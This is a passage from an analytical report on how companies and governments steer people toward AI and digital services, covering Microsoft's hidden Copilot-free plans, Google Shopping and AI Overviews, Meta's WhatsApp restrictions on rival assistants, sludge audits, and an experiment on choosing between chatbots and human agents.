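If Microsoft had openly raised the price and offered no Classic plan, the second and third subscribers would have been no better off, but Microsoft would have resembled Frankfurt's merchant, who makes his customers a poorer offer without wronging them. Customers had no right to a plan without Copilot, but they did have a legal right not to be misled about their choices, and the ACCC's case depends on that right. The alleged wrong is closer to deception than to coercion, although the false choice between paying more and losing Office may have felt like a threat.

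Cass-Gottlieb alleged that Microsoft had deliberately hidden the Classic plans to get more people onto the more expensive ones. The ACCC asked the court for penalties, compensation for customers and other remedies. Microsoft first said that trust and transparency were "top priorities" and that it was reviewing the claim, according to TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*. In November 2025 it apologised to subscribers by email and acknowledged it could have been clearer about the plans without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to those who switched to Classic by the end of the year.

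Microsoft could also have used that email to estimate the effect of the concealment, by counting how many people switched once they knew about the Classic plan. The count would be rough, because the refund gave people an extra reason to switch, while others would have missed the email or not bothered to act on it. A better test would have been to list the Classic plan in the renewal notices sent to a random half of subscribers in 2024 and compare their choices with those of the other half.

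Even that test would measure only what people paid for. A subscriber who renewed because she saw no other way to keep Word may never have opened Copilot, and Microsoft's usage records could show how many subscribers never have. Without those records, a rise in Copilot subscriptions is weak evidence of how many people chose to use AI.

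## Platforms that favour their own AI: Google Search and WhatsApp

Microsoft hid one of its own plans from its subscribers. A company that runs a platform can similarly disadvantage other companies' products by giving its own better placement or access, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. Google and Meta both make AI products. Google also controls its search results page, and Meta controls the messaging app WhatsApp, where people come across competing services. Self-preferencing makes a competing service harder to reach, or removes it from the place where someone would have looked for it, without raising its price or adding a wait.

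The best evidence on how much that distance matters comes from an older case about shopping.

### Google Shopping and the fourth page

A comparison shopping site lists what different shops charge for the same product. Google launched its own, called Froogle, in Europe in 2004, when several others were already well established there. It did badly, and in 2006 someone at Google wrote in an internal document that "Froogle simply doesn't work".

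In 2008 Google began promoting its comparison shopping service through its search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017). The Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, objected that Google showed its own service at or near the top of the results and exempted it from ranking criteria that pushed rival sites down the list. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page.

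Someone searching for a kettle could therefore see Google's offers at once, but had to click through three more pages to find a competing site. Both services were free, and the extra clicks might have taken half a minute. Few people would have made them, because most had no reason to expect anything useful on those pages.

The Commission found that on desktop computers, the ten results on the first page get about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result alone gets about 35%. The first result on the second page gets 1%. Search engines try to put the most useful results first, so usefulness rather than position might explain these differences. The Commission therefore also tested what happens when the same result moves, and found that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The effect was stronger on phones, which have smaller screens.

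Reading past two extra search results takes a second or two. Closing Social Security offices took up far more of people's time, yet applications for disability benefits fell by only 10 per cent. The availability of substitutes probably explains the difference. A shopper whose usual site slips to third place can use a similar one in first place, whereas disability benefits have no close substitute. Friction moves people most easily, and with the least harm, when the easier option is almost as good.

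The Commission then looked at traffic:

| Country | Growth in visits to Google's service since it began the practice | Sudden falls in visits to certain rival sites |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | 35-fold | Up to 92% |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |

The growth figures can mislead, because a service that started with very few visitors can grow 45-fold and still be small, and the British figure covers about nine years in which online shopping was growing anyway. The sudden falls in traffic are better evidence, because they followed Google's demotions and the Commission found that other factors could not explain them. But they were recorded at particular sites, so they don't show what happened to the average rival. Some sites later recovered part of their traffic, though never all of it.

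Google introduced the practice in Germany and Britain in January 2008, in France in October 2010, and in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands in May 2011. A researcher with monthly traffic data for each country could use these staggered dates to estimate the effect on rivals, as Wu and Meyer did with Indiana's counties.

None of these figures shows what happened to shoppers. If a rival site lost 85 of every 100 visitors, some of the 85 used Google's service instead, some went straight to a shop and some stopped comparing prices. To measure the harm to shoppers, the Commission would have needed to know whether they paid more or bought something worse.

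The Commission could analyse 1.7 billion search queries because it had the power to demand them from Google. Outsiders have since measured part of the same effect without the company's help. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged the results people saw on Google and Bing and recorded how their clicks changed. Position affected clicks more for queries with many candidate results, probably including most searches for a common product.

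### Google's defence

Google's defenders made two main arguments. Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association that represents large technology companies, argued in 2017 that Google had improved its search engine by adding shopping results, and that any competitor's improvement hurts its rivals. It also argued that comparison sites happened to do badly under Google's new general ranking criteria, and that Google had never singled out competitors.

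The second argument is consistent with the Commission's findings, but it leaves out Google's exemption of its own service. A rule that demotes every site that mostly lists other shops' goods treats all rivals alike, and it may be justified, since users can find such pages tiresome. But Google's own service also lists other shops' goods. If the rule improves results for users, it should apply to Google's service too.

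The first argument is harder to answer, because a box of pictures and prices at the top of the page may well be more useful than a link to another site. The Commission objected to Google reserving the box for its own service, not to the box itself.

A lower court upheld most of the decision in 2021, and Google lost its final appeal in September 2024, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the judges held that a dominant company that favours its own product does not, "as a general rule", depart from fair competition, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory. Their reasons were specific to this market, where comparison sites needed the traffic that Google sent them, users rarely looked beyond the first few results, and the sites could not replace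 the lost visitors from elsewhere. The click evidence was therefore part of the legal case as well as a measure of the damage.

Google also argued that the Commission should have applied the strict test for companies that refuse to share their infrastructure, under which a competitor has to show that it cannot do business without access. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this because Google already let rivals into its results, and the case was about whether it treated them as well as it treated itself.

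The Commission ordered Google to position and display rival services by the same methods as its own. An auditor can check compliance by taking an offer from Google's service, attributing it to a competitor, and seeing whether the ranking system puts it in the same place. The auditor doesn't have to decide how many clicks a rival deserves.

### Do people prefer Google or just stay with it?

About 90 per cent of the world's web searches go through Google. The company attributes its share to its quality and says competition is "only a click away". US officials argued that the share is also due to the $26 billion a year Google pays to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had acted illegally.

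Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested these explanations on 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. At the start, 96 per cent did most of their searches on Google. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned them to a control group, where nothing changed, or to one of three treatments:

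| Treatment | What participants did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Said which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Could take $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were on Bing two months later |
| Switch bonus | Could take a payment, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then made a free choice | 58% accepted the $10, and 33% of those chose to keep Bing |

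Nearly all participants stayed with Google when they had to think about switching and it took almost no effort. This first result is weaker support for Google than it seems, because most of them had little experience of Bing. In the switch-bonus group, about 19 per cent of those offered $10 later chose Bing without being paid to keep it (0.58 × 0.33), compared with 1.2 per cent of those the researchers simply asked. Using Bing for two weeks accounts for the difference. Of the participants who decided to keep Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

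The default-change group shows inertia as well as learning. Bing's share among those who accepted the money fell slowly, to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. Of those who stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. So for every 100 people who took the $10, roughly 17 were still using Bing two months later because they liked it and 19 out of inertia, though the two groups' search logs would look the same.

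Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 per cent, so many of them hardly cared which engine they used. The share was 64 per cent at $10 and only 74 per cent at $25, so about a quarter turned down $25 to stay with Google.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model of the choice. In the model, the effort of switching is negligible, but 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive to the setting. Removing effort, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality together would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent, but most people would still choose Google.

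The study has limits that matter for AI. It covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. The participants were paid survey-takers who were richer and better educated than average. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in lawsuits. Microsoft owns Bing, which supplied some of the data, although the main results come from the experiment.

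The most useful finding for an auditor is that people's answers depend on what they have tried. A platform could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its users chose its own assistant when asked, but this would be weak evidence of what they prefer if they had never used another. If a company pushes people into using its AI and many of them stay, some will have discovered that they like it and others will have forgotten how they came to use it. To distinguish between them, the company would need to ask them or offer them an easy way to switch back.

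### AI answers above the links

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links for many searches. These summaries push the links down the page, as Google's shopping box did. They also reduce the need for links, because the summary may already answer the user's question.

In 2025 users could not switch the summaries off. They could select a "Web" filter that showed only links, but they had to do so for each search. This takes a second or two, and the evidence on defaults suggests that most people would not bother, including many who would rather not see a summary.

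The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

The summaries did not necessarily halve the number of clicks. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, such as full questions, and people who ask full questions may need to click less anyway. The Commission avoided this problem in the shopping case by looking at what happened when the same result changed position. The equivalent test here would be to show a summary to a random half of the people who type the same query.

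Even a real fall in clicks could be good for users. If the answer is at the top of the page, someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol saves time. But a person who reads a wrong summary about a drug interaction and doesn't click is worse off. Counting clicks can't distinguish these cases, so a test would also need to record whether people searched again soon afterwards and whether the summaries were correct.

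The websites differ from the comparison sites because Google builds its summaries partly from the websites' text. In 2025 a publisher could keep its text out of the summaries only with controls that also removed or shortened the preview under its ordinary link, or took the page out of search altogether. A separate control covered the training of Google's Gemini models but not the search summaries.

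A publisher therefore had little to gain from refusing. Suppose ten news sites report the same story and one withdraws its text. Google can still write the summary from the other nine, so it stays at the top of the page and takes as many clicks from the news sites as before. The site that refused also loses its preview. All ten might be better off if they refused together, but each has a reason to keep its text available.

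The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' content without paying them fairly, and whether publishers could refuse only by giving up their place in search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

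A separate opt-out would remove the penalty for refusing, but the summary would still appear above the publisher's link. The remedy from the shopping case is also hard to apply. Google can rank a rival's shopping offers by the same method as its own, but it is less clear what equal treatment would mean for an answer Google writes itself. Google could let users choose which company's AI writes the summary, or let them turn it off permanently.

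### WhatsApp bans rival assistants

In WhatsApp, both the favoured product and the excluded products are AI. Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to the app in Europe in March 2025. That July, the Italian Competition Authority began investigating whether Meta was "imposing" the assistant on people who had not asked for it.

At that point, WhatsApp users could also talk to other companies' assistants, including ChatGPT. Those companies connected their assistants through the WhatsApp Business Platform, a set of tools for linking a company's own software to the app. An airline can use the platform to send boarding passes and answer passengers' questions, and an AI company could use it to answer questions on any topic.

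On 15 October 2025, Meta announced terms that barred AI companies from WhatsApp's business tools when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" thing they offered, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. An airline could keep its chatbot because it mainly sells flights, but OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The terms took full effect on 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp in most of the world.

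Before that date, on 24 December, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) ordered Meta to suspend the terms because the damage to competition might be irreparable by the time its investigation finished. A legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, had argued that the ban was probably illegal under an earlier European judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. That judgment gives a dominant company less freedom to refuse others access to a platform it built for them to use. Google had at least kept rivals in its search results, whereas Meta was removing them from tools they already used.

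Meta called the Italian decision "fundamentally flawed". It told Reuters that AI chatbots were straining systems it had not designed for such a load (*Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025).

The claim is plausible. A passenger might exchange five messages with an airline in a year, while someone who uses an assistant for homework or recipes might exchange fifty in a day. But the ban was poorly designed for a problem of volume. It depended on what a business offered, not on how many messages it sent, so it excluded a start-up with a thousand users and allowed a huge retailer with a busy chatbot. A limit on messages, or a charge that covered the cost of carrying them, would have dealt with the strain more directly. The European Commission later rejected the argument that technical pressure justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order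 over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### From a ban to a fee

In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it might order the company to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp. On 4 March Meta announced that they could return for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* put the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 for each message an assistant sends, depending on the country. Meta said the change removed the need for any immediate intervention.

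A fee of a few cents per message adds up because an assistant sends many messages. If someone asks ten questions a day and gets each answer in a single message, the assistant's maker would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for 300 messages. If each answer is split into three messages, as in one of Meta's own examples, the monthly bill is between €44 and €119. Many users of such assistants pay nothing for them.

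In April the Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Meta then made two offers within about a week of each other in May. One was free access up to a certain amount of use, with a fee beyond it, according to The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp*. The other was free access for a month while the two sides negotiated, according to The Star's *Meta seeks to avoid EU fine with free WhatsApp access* (2026).

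On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, under which access was free. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the company had five working days to comply or face a possible fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the Commission, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors". She gave no calculation, but the sums above suggest that she was right about any assistant that is free to use.

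Access now depends on the country. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated in October, sets out the position:

| Where the user is | Terms for rival general-purpose assistants |
|---|---|
| Italy | Fee from 16 February 2026, free since 13 May |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | Fee from 11 March 2026, free since 13 May |
| Brazil | Fee since 11 March 2026 |
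| Türkiye | Free since 15 October 2026 |
| Everywhere else | Banned |

Meta allows rival assistants only where the law requires it. Türkiye's competition authority opened its own investigation in June and ordered Meta not to put rival assistants at a practical disadvantage (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*).

Meta said it would appeal against the European order. It complained that "some of the largest companies in the world" could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

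That complaint was weak in June but has become stronger. The fee covered replies to users who had written first, and Meta was not charging other businesses for such replies at the time. Between March and May, an airline's chatbot could answer a question for free, while OpenAI had to pay for the same kind of message from ChatGPT. On 1 October Meta began charging all other businesses for these replies again, so in Europe an airline now has to pay for them while OpenAI does not.

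The obvious compromise is to charge everyone the same fee, which resembles the rule the Commission set for Google Shopping. This would be fairer to the airline, but Meta AI would still have an advantage over its rivals because Meta would be paying the fee to itself. A fee that covered only the cost of carrying messages would reduce this advantage, because Meta bears that cost for its own assistant too.

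A fee charged to one party can also become friction for another. WhatsApp users would not pay this fee, but if ChatGPT's maker left because it was too high, its users there would have to install a separate app, create an account and remember to open it. However, the fee did make the pressure easier to judge, because the Commission could compare a published rate with what an assistant earns. By contrast, it had to assess Meta's claim about strained systems from technical evidence that Meta held.

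### Rivals as the main victims

The Commission moved much faster against Meta than it had against Google. It fined Google more than nine years after the practice began, when rivals had already lost most of the traffic they would lose. It ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp less than five months after the ban took effect. Because it acted sooner, it has weaker evidence against Meta. It has found only that Meta broke the law "at first sight", and it has not published anything like the click and traffic figures from the shopping case.

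Meta may have better figures. Its billing system counts messages from AI companies as a separate category in each country, so the company could see how far they fell when the fee began in March and whether they recovered when it ended in May. It could also compare Meta AI's use in Europe, where rivals are allowed, with its use in countries where they are still banned. If Meta AI is equally popular in both, the ban probably did little to steer users.

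That is a real possibility, because the friction for users is small. Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, since people can use ChatGPT in its own app or on its website. The Commission disagreed. The search experiment partly supports each side. Most people stayed with the product they knew even when switching was easy, which suggests that many WhatsApp users would choose Meta AI, or no assistant, even if others were available. But a large minority changed their minds once they had tried the alternative, and a ban keeps WhatsApp users from coming across alternatives in an app they open every day.

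Helping rivals can also make users worse off. In Allcott and colleagues' model, making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost the average user $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing through inattention. A choice screen when people first install the browser would help users slightly but add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. The most promising remedy they tested was to start everyone on Bing and ask them to choose a search engine later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. The order against Meta carries less of this risk because it adds options to WhatsApp without removing any.

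These cases also fit the tests of coercion poorly. A WhatsApp user who can no longer reach ChatGPT in the app has lost a convenience, but she had no right to it and can get the same service elsewhere. The legal claim belongs to the companies that Meta shut out. A man whose benefits office has reduced its phone staff may have a right to be served and nowhere else to go, so the friction does him more harm even if it pushes fewer people into using AI.

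He is also less likely to get a remedy. The comparison sites and AI companies could measure their own losses, pay lawyers and complain to a regulator that had the power to demand the platform's data. Half of the complainants against Meta were American AI companies. A benefits office has no competitor that loses money when its phone line gets worse. Nobody may have both the motive and the records to count the callers who give up, unless an auditor or a legislature orders it.

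## Sludge audits as a way of counting time and steps

Some governments have begun to count the friction in their own services using the sludge audits that Cass Sunstein proposed. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein argued that public and private institutions should routinely conduct these audits. He accepted that friction can protect privacy, give officials useful information and direct benefits to the people who most need them. But he thought these justifications usually worked better in principle than in practice, so he wanted institutions to weigh the burdens of friction against its benefits.

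### The New South Wales method

The New South Wales government made the proposal a standard procedure. Its Behavioural Insights Unit had counted more than 110 audits by 2025, according to *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a talk hosted by BETA, the Australian federal government's behavioural science team.

A team usually audits a process that it runs itself, such as issuing a licence or handling complaints. It can start with a one-page version to find out roughly where the trouble is. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) lists seven steps for the full audit:

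1. Map the process, listing everything a user has to do, including things staff never see, such as hunting for a document.
2. Collect data on what users do and how long it takes them.
3. Estimate the time for each step.
4. Score how easy each step is, using a written scale for that kind of task.
5. Look for steps that shut some people out.
6. Decide which problems matter most.
7. Design a fix.

The team then repeats the audit to measure the effect of the fix. Earlier versions of the method also put a price on the time users and the government spent.

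The scores run from one to five. By 2022 the unit had written 80 scales, each for a different kind of interaction, according to BETA's *Sludge and complex consumer choices* (2022). The scales give auditors a common standard, but scoring still takes judgement. Atzori's *Measuring Administrative Friction* calls existing audit models "conceptually vague and difficult to operationalize". Times are easier to check than scores, because a second auditor can watch people fill in the same form.

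### Before and after the fixes

One of the first audits, in 2020, covered licences for builders. An application took 26 hours on average, spread over weeks or months, and applicants spent ten of those hours collecting documents. A quarter of them still had to correct mistakes or fill gaps afterwards, which the auditors blamed on unclear instructions. After the licensing agency rewrote its instructions and letters, follow-up enquiries fell by 32 per cent, and the unit estimated that about 3,000 more builders a year got their licences sooner.

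If the share of applicants who needed a follow-up fell in proportion, it went from 25 to 17 per cent. The published result covers only these enquiries, so it doesn't show whether the 26 hours fell.

The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* also reports that changes to a scheme called "Free Trees" cut the time customers spent by 73 per cent, a saving the unit valued at A$213 per order. That implies the customer's time was worth about A$292 per order before the changes and about A$79 afterwards.

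A before-and-after comparison can make a fix appear to have caused a change that would have happened anyway. This risk is small for the time a form takes, which depends directly on the form, but larger for the number of enquiries, which also depends on who applies that year.

Audits can also reveal friction that an agency's performance targets miss. Heritage NSW, which protects historic places, issued only 40 per cent of its permits on time in 2022. Two years later it was reaching its target of 90 per cent, but customers still faced delays and frustration. Its first audit led it to automate a manual step in the advice it gives local councils, which cut processing time by 41 hours. In a later audit, one of its employees tried to nominate a site for the state heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate.

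An audit at Revenue NSW, which collects fines, found that customers believed staff were still working on complaints that staff had already marked as resolved. A chatbot's containment figure can likewise include cases that customers think are still open.

### What other countries found

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with New South Wales to test the method elsewhere. Sixteen teams from 14 countries audited their own services, and the OECD's *Fixing frictions*, published in July 2024, drew nine principles from their experience. Several of them address the ways a process map can oversimplify what people do. Auditors should allow for people who go back, skip steps or take another path, and should interview users instead of relying on what staff assume. The OECD also recommended testing fixes with randomised trials, or with before-and-after comparisons if a team lacks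 the resources for a trial.

A Brazilian team audited a process that resembles an AI route with a slower alternative: recovering access to a gov.br account, the login for about 4,800 government services. The government gets more than 105 million recovery requests a year, and automation handles 97 per cent of them, according to OECD's *Spotting the sludge*. That leaves more than three million requests. A Brazilian official said that the remaining barriers mainly affected the most vulnerable people, especially in the version of the process that uses a form. An average across all users would have hidden these barriers.

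The audit also found a message near the end of the process that told people to expect a 48-hour wait, and many gave up at that point. OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* explains that the real wait was under 30 minutes. As with the airport face scans, people responded to the delay they expected, so an auditor who only timed the wait would have missed the reason they left.

A newer Brazilian audit shows how much users' steps can differ from the route a service's designers planned. In 2025 a team from the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services studied a website where self-employed people register to sell services to public bodies. *FCINCO in action* (2025) lists ten steps in the planned route, which should take six to eight minutes. The team then watched four people try it. One took about 41 steps, including several trips back to the tutorial, before an error about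 her company or account stopped the process. Only one of the four got as far as choosing which services to offer.

Four people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that the ten-step map was wrong. The website was an ordinary self-service system, not AI. So far, no published sludge audit appears to have timed a chatbot against the human staff who do the same job.

### The paperwork hours of US agencies

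The United States has a much older measure of friction. Since 1980 the Paperwork Reduction Act has required federal agencies to estimate how long people spend on each form or other request for information:

hours per year = number of respondents × responses per respondent × average hours per response

CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) reports a total of 11.6 billion hours as of March 2026. The main income tax form alone accounts for 2.1 billion hours, from about 169 million responses at roughly 12 hours each. CPA Practice Advisor values those 2.1 billion hours at more than $97 billion, or about $46 an hour.

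The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds up the agencies' figures, and the total can change a great deal without anyone's paperwork getting easier or harder. OMB (2023) put it at 11.4 billion hours for fiscal 2018. By 2021 it was just under 10 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*.

Much of that fall came from the Treasury, which cut its estimate for business tax filers by more than 2 billion hours. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, links the change to a forecast of 200,000 fewer filers. That could explain the whole cut only if each of those businesses spent about 10,000 hours a year on its taxes, the work of about five full-time employees. The Treasury must have changed other assumptions too, probably about how long a return takes.

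Something similar happened on a smaller scale in fiscal 2023, when the total rose by 160 million hours to 10.5 billion. OMB's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024) shows that agencies' new estimates of existing paperwork added 171 million hours, while lapsed approvals removed 77 million. The remaining increase of about 66 million hours came from everything else, including new laws and agencies' own decisions. By late 2024 the total had reached a record 12.1 billion hours, according to American Action Forum's *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform*. The government had reported savings of about 34.5 million hours, or 0.3 per cent of that total.

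Outsiders rarely test the estimates. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined them in 2018 and wanted agencies to consult the public more. OMB thought the usual public comment periods were enough in most cases. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argues that these periods mostly go unused. It also says delays under the Act lead agencies to put off or abandon collecting information that would improve policy. That could include surveys of people who gave up on a form, since such surveys generally need approval under the same Act.

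In 2022, OMB told agencies to count more of the burden in benefit programmes, including delays due to stress and the time people need to understand the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that this could make the estimates more complete but also higher. A rising total may therefore partly reflect better counting.

The formula has a deeper problem for studying friction: it counts only people who respond. Suppose 100,000 people fill in a one-hour form. If the agency adds six minutes of questions and 15 per cent of people give up, the official burden falls from 100,000 hours to 93,500, even though the form is now worse for everyone.

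### What the dropouts lose

A sludge audit can avoid this mistake by counting what dropouts lose separately from the time applicants spend. Suppose 200,000 people a year start an application that takes 45 minutes. They spend 150,000 hours in total, worth $4.5 million at $30 an hour. If 10 per cent of them give up on the last page, and each would have received something worth $500, those 20,000 people lose $10 million, more than twice the value of everyone's time.

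The number of users doesn't affect which cost is larger. The dropouts' loss exceeds the cost of time whenever the service is worth more than

0.75 hours × $30 / 0.10 = $225

to each of them. At the $46 an hour implied by the tax figures, the threshold is $345. Many welfare benefits pay more than that in a month.

The calculation overstates the loss by attributing every dropout to friction. Some would have turned out to be ineligible, and others changed their minds or came back later. If only 8,000 of the 20,000 were entitled to the $500 and left for good because of the hassle, the loss would be $4 million, slightly less than the cost of time. If the service is a cash benefit, the government keeps what the dropouts fail to claim, so not all of their loss is a loss to society.

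Even so, including dropouts can change which fix looks best. Here are two possible changes to the original example:

| | Cost of users' time | Dropouts' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.5 million | $10 million | $14.5 million |
| Shorten the form to 30 minutes, with the same dropout rate | $3 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Add five minutes of help that halves the dropout rate | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |

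An auditor who counted only minutes would choose a shorter form over one that offers help, even if the help did more good. The New South Wales education authority added a question to its form for new teachers. The extra question helped them avoid a common error and shortened the approval process by more than a day, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services*.

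### Auditing a bot and an adviser

A sludge audit normally follows one process. An office that offers both a chatbot and human advisers has two, and auditing only one of them can give the wrong answer. Suppose an office audits both routes for callers with a missing payment, and repeats the audit a year later:

| | First audit | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the bot | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
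| Callers whose problem the bot solves | 60% | 60% |
| Time to wait for and speak to an adviser | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

An audit of the bot alone would show that it had become twice as fast. The effort gap has grown by 36 minutes, from 8 to 44. The faster bot accounts for only 6 of those minutes, and the slower phone line accounts for the other 30.

People who start with the bot are also worse off on average. Four in ten of them still need an adviser, so their average time has gone from 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 20 minutes to 6 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. To find this out, the auditor has to keep timing callers after the bot hands them over, instead of treating their time with the adviser as a separate process.

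Teams in New South Wales repeat an audit after they have fixed something, but a phone line can deteriorate for years without any change that would prompt a new audit. To detect deterioration, an auditor would need to repeat the count on fixed dates, and especially before an office launches a bot or cuts staff. New South Wales's joint audit of ten complaint processes offers a model for comparing the counts. The unit matched the steps that the processes had in common, such as submitting a form and waiting, and compared the range of times as well as the average.

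Counting clicks is an easier way to compare two routes. *Dark patterns and sludge audits* examined 14 large online services, partly using an "equal clicks principle", which holds that leaving a service should take no more clicks than joining it. A regulator could similarly require that reaching a person take no more clicks than reaching the bot. The study discusses the principle's limitations, and the main one here is that click counts leave out waiting time, since a single click can put someone in a fifty-minute queue.

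Who does the audit also matters, because the method relies on teams that want to improve their own services. An agency that hopes to move people online may see a neglected phone line as a success. The New South Wales Behavioural Insights Unit, which runs the audits, also advises public servants on how to get customers to switch from in-person to digital services (*Behavioural Insights Unit guides*). The two aims are compatible if the digital service is better, but an auditor with no stake in the switch would be more likely to notice when it isn't. *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits* (Mills, 2024) proposes similar audits as a tool for regulators of online design.

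Even an independent auditor who times both routes will miss people who never start. When US Social Security offices closed, for example, an auditor could have timed the longer drives and waits accurately without noticing that fewer people were applying.

Comparing the number of people who use a service with the number entitled to it helps to show how many are missing out. Some of the New South Wales teams tracked take-up as well as time. After one audit, attendance at children's health checks rose by 24 per cent.

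Distress is harder to count than time or steps. Two people may each wait 20 minutes, one to change an address and the other to ask why the money for this week's rent has not arrived, and the audit will record the same time for both. The scoring scales and equity checks prompt auditors to consider stress and embarrassment, and the New South Wales guide recommends surveys because waiting times can miss them. The guide also cites research in which personal contact with staff made people feel that an organisation had handled their complaint more fairly. If that is right, people with complaints may value an adviser more than a bot, even when both take the same time and reach the same result.

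## Estimating how hard friction pushes

A sludge audit can show that reaching a person takes 30 minutes longer than using a bot, but not how many callers use the bot for that reason. To find that out, an auditor needs evidence of how people choose when one route takes more effort than the other. In a few experiments, people had to sit through the waits they chose. Surveys, in which people only say what they would do, are more common.

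### Waiting a few seconds longer to avoid a bot

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) opens with a survey of 400 people about a recent contact with a company. More than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who had used a live agent. But the chatbots had solved only 34 to 42 per cent of the problems, while the agents had solved 79 to 87 per cent. Today's chatbots probably solve a larger share than those in the survey did.

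In the main experiment, participants chose between queuing for an agent who always solved the problem and starting at once with a bot that might fail. If the bot failed, they then had to queue for the agent. They knew the bot's success rate and the length of each stage. The 597 participants whose answers Kagan and colleagues analysed each made 33 such choices, then had to sit through three of them, picked at random, before they got paid.

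In a typical choice, the agent route took 20 seconds in the queue and 20 with the agent. The bot took 20 seconds and solved half the problems, and the rest went through the agent route, so the bot route averaged 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds, the same as the agent route. With a success rate of 75 per cent, the average fell to 30 seconds, and anyone who cared only about average time would have chosen the bot. When the bot route was faster, the share of people who took it was between 10 and 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had cared only about average time.

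Most of this reluctance had little to do with AI. Kagan and colleagues ran a version that involved no uncertainty and didn't mention bots or agents. One route had a single service stage and the other had two. Participants still chose the two-stage route in only about 4.4 of every 11 decisions, rather than the 5.5 expected if they had treated the routes equally. Uncertainty about whether the first stage would work put off more people. Adding the labels "chatbot" and "live agent" made no significant difference when the waits were short, but lowered the bot's share further when the waits were twice as long. When both routes performed identically, people showed no preference, with 56 of 113 choosing the human in one test and 49 of 100 in another.

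An effort gap measured in average minutes understates how unattractive an unreliable bot is. Even if two routes both average 20 minutes, many people will avoid the one that might end in a transfer and a second queue.

When the waits were longer, telling participants the average total time of each route raised the bot's share by up to 20 points. The bot's share fell by 7 points when a research assistant played the agent in a live chat, replacing the on-screen prompts. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a bot that was far faster than a human overcame people's bias against bots.

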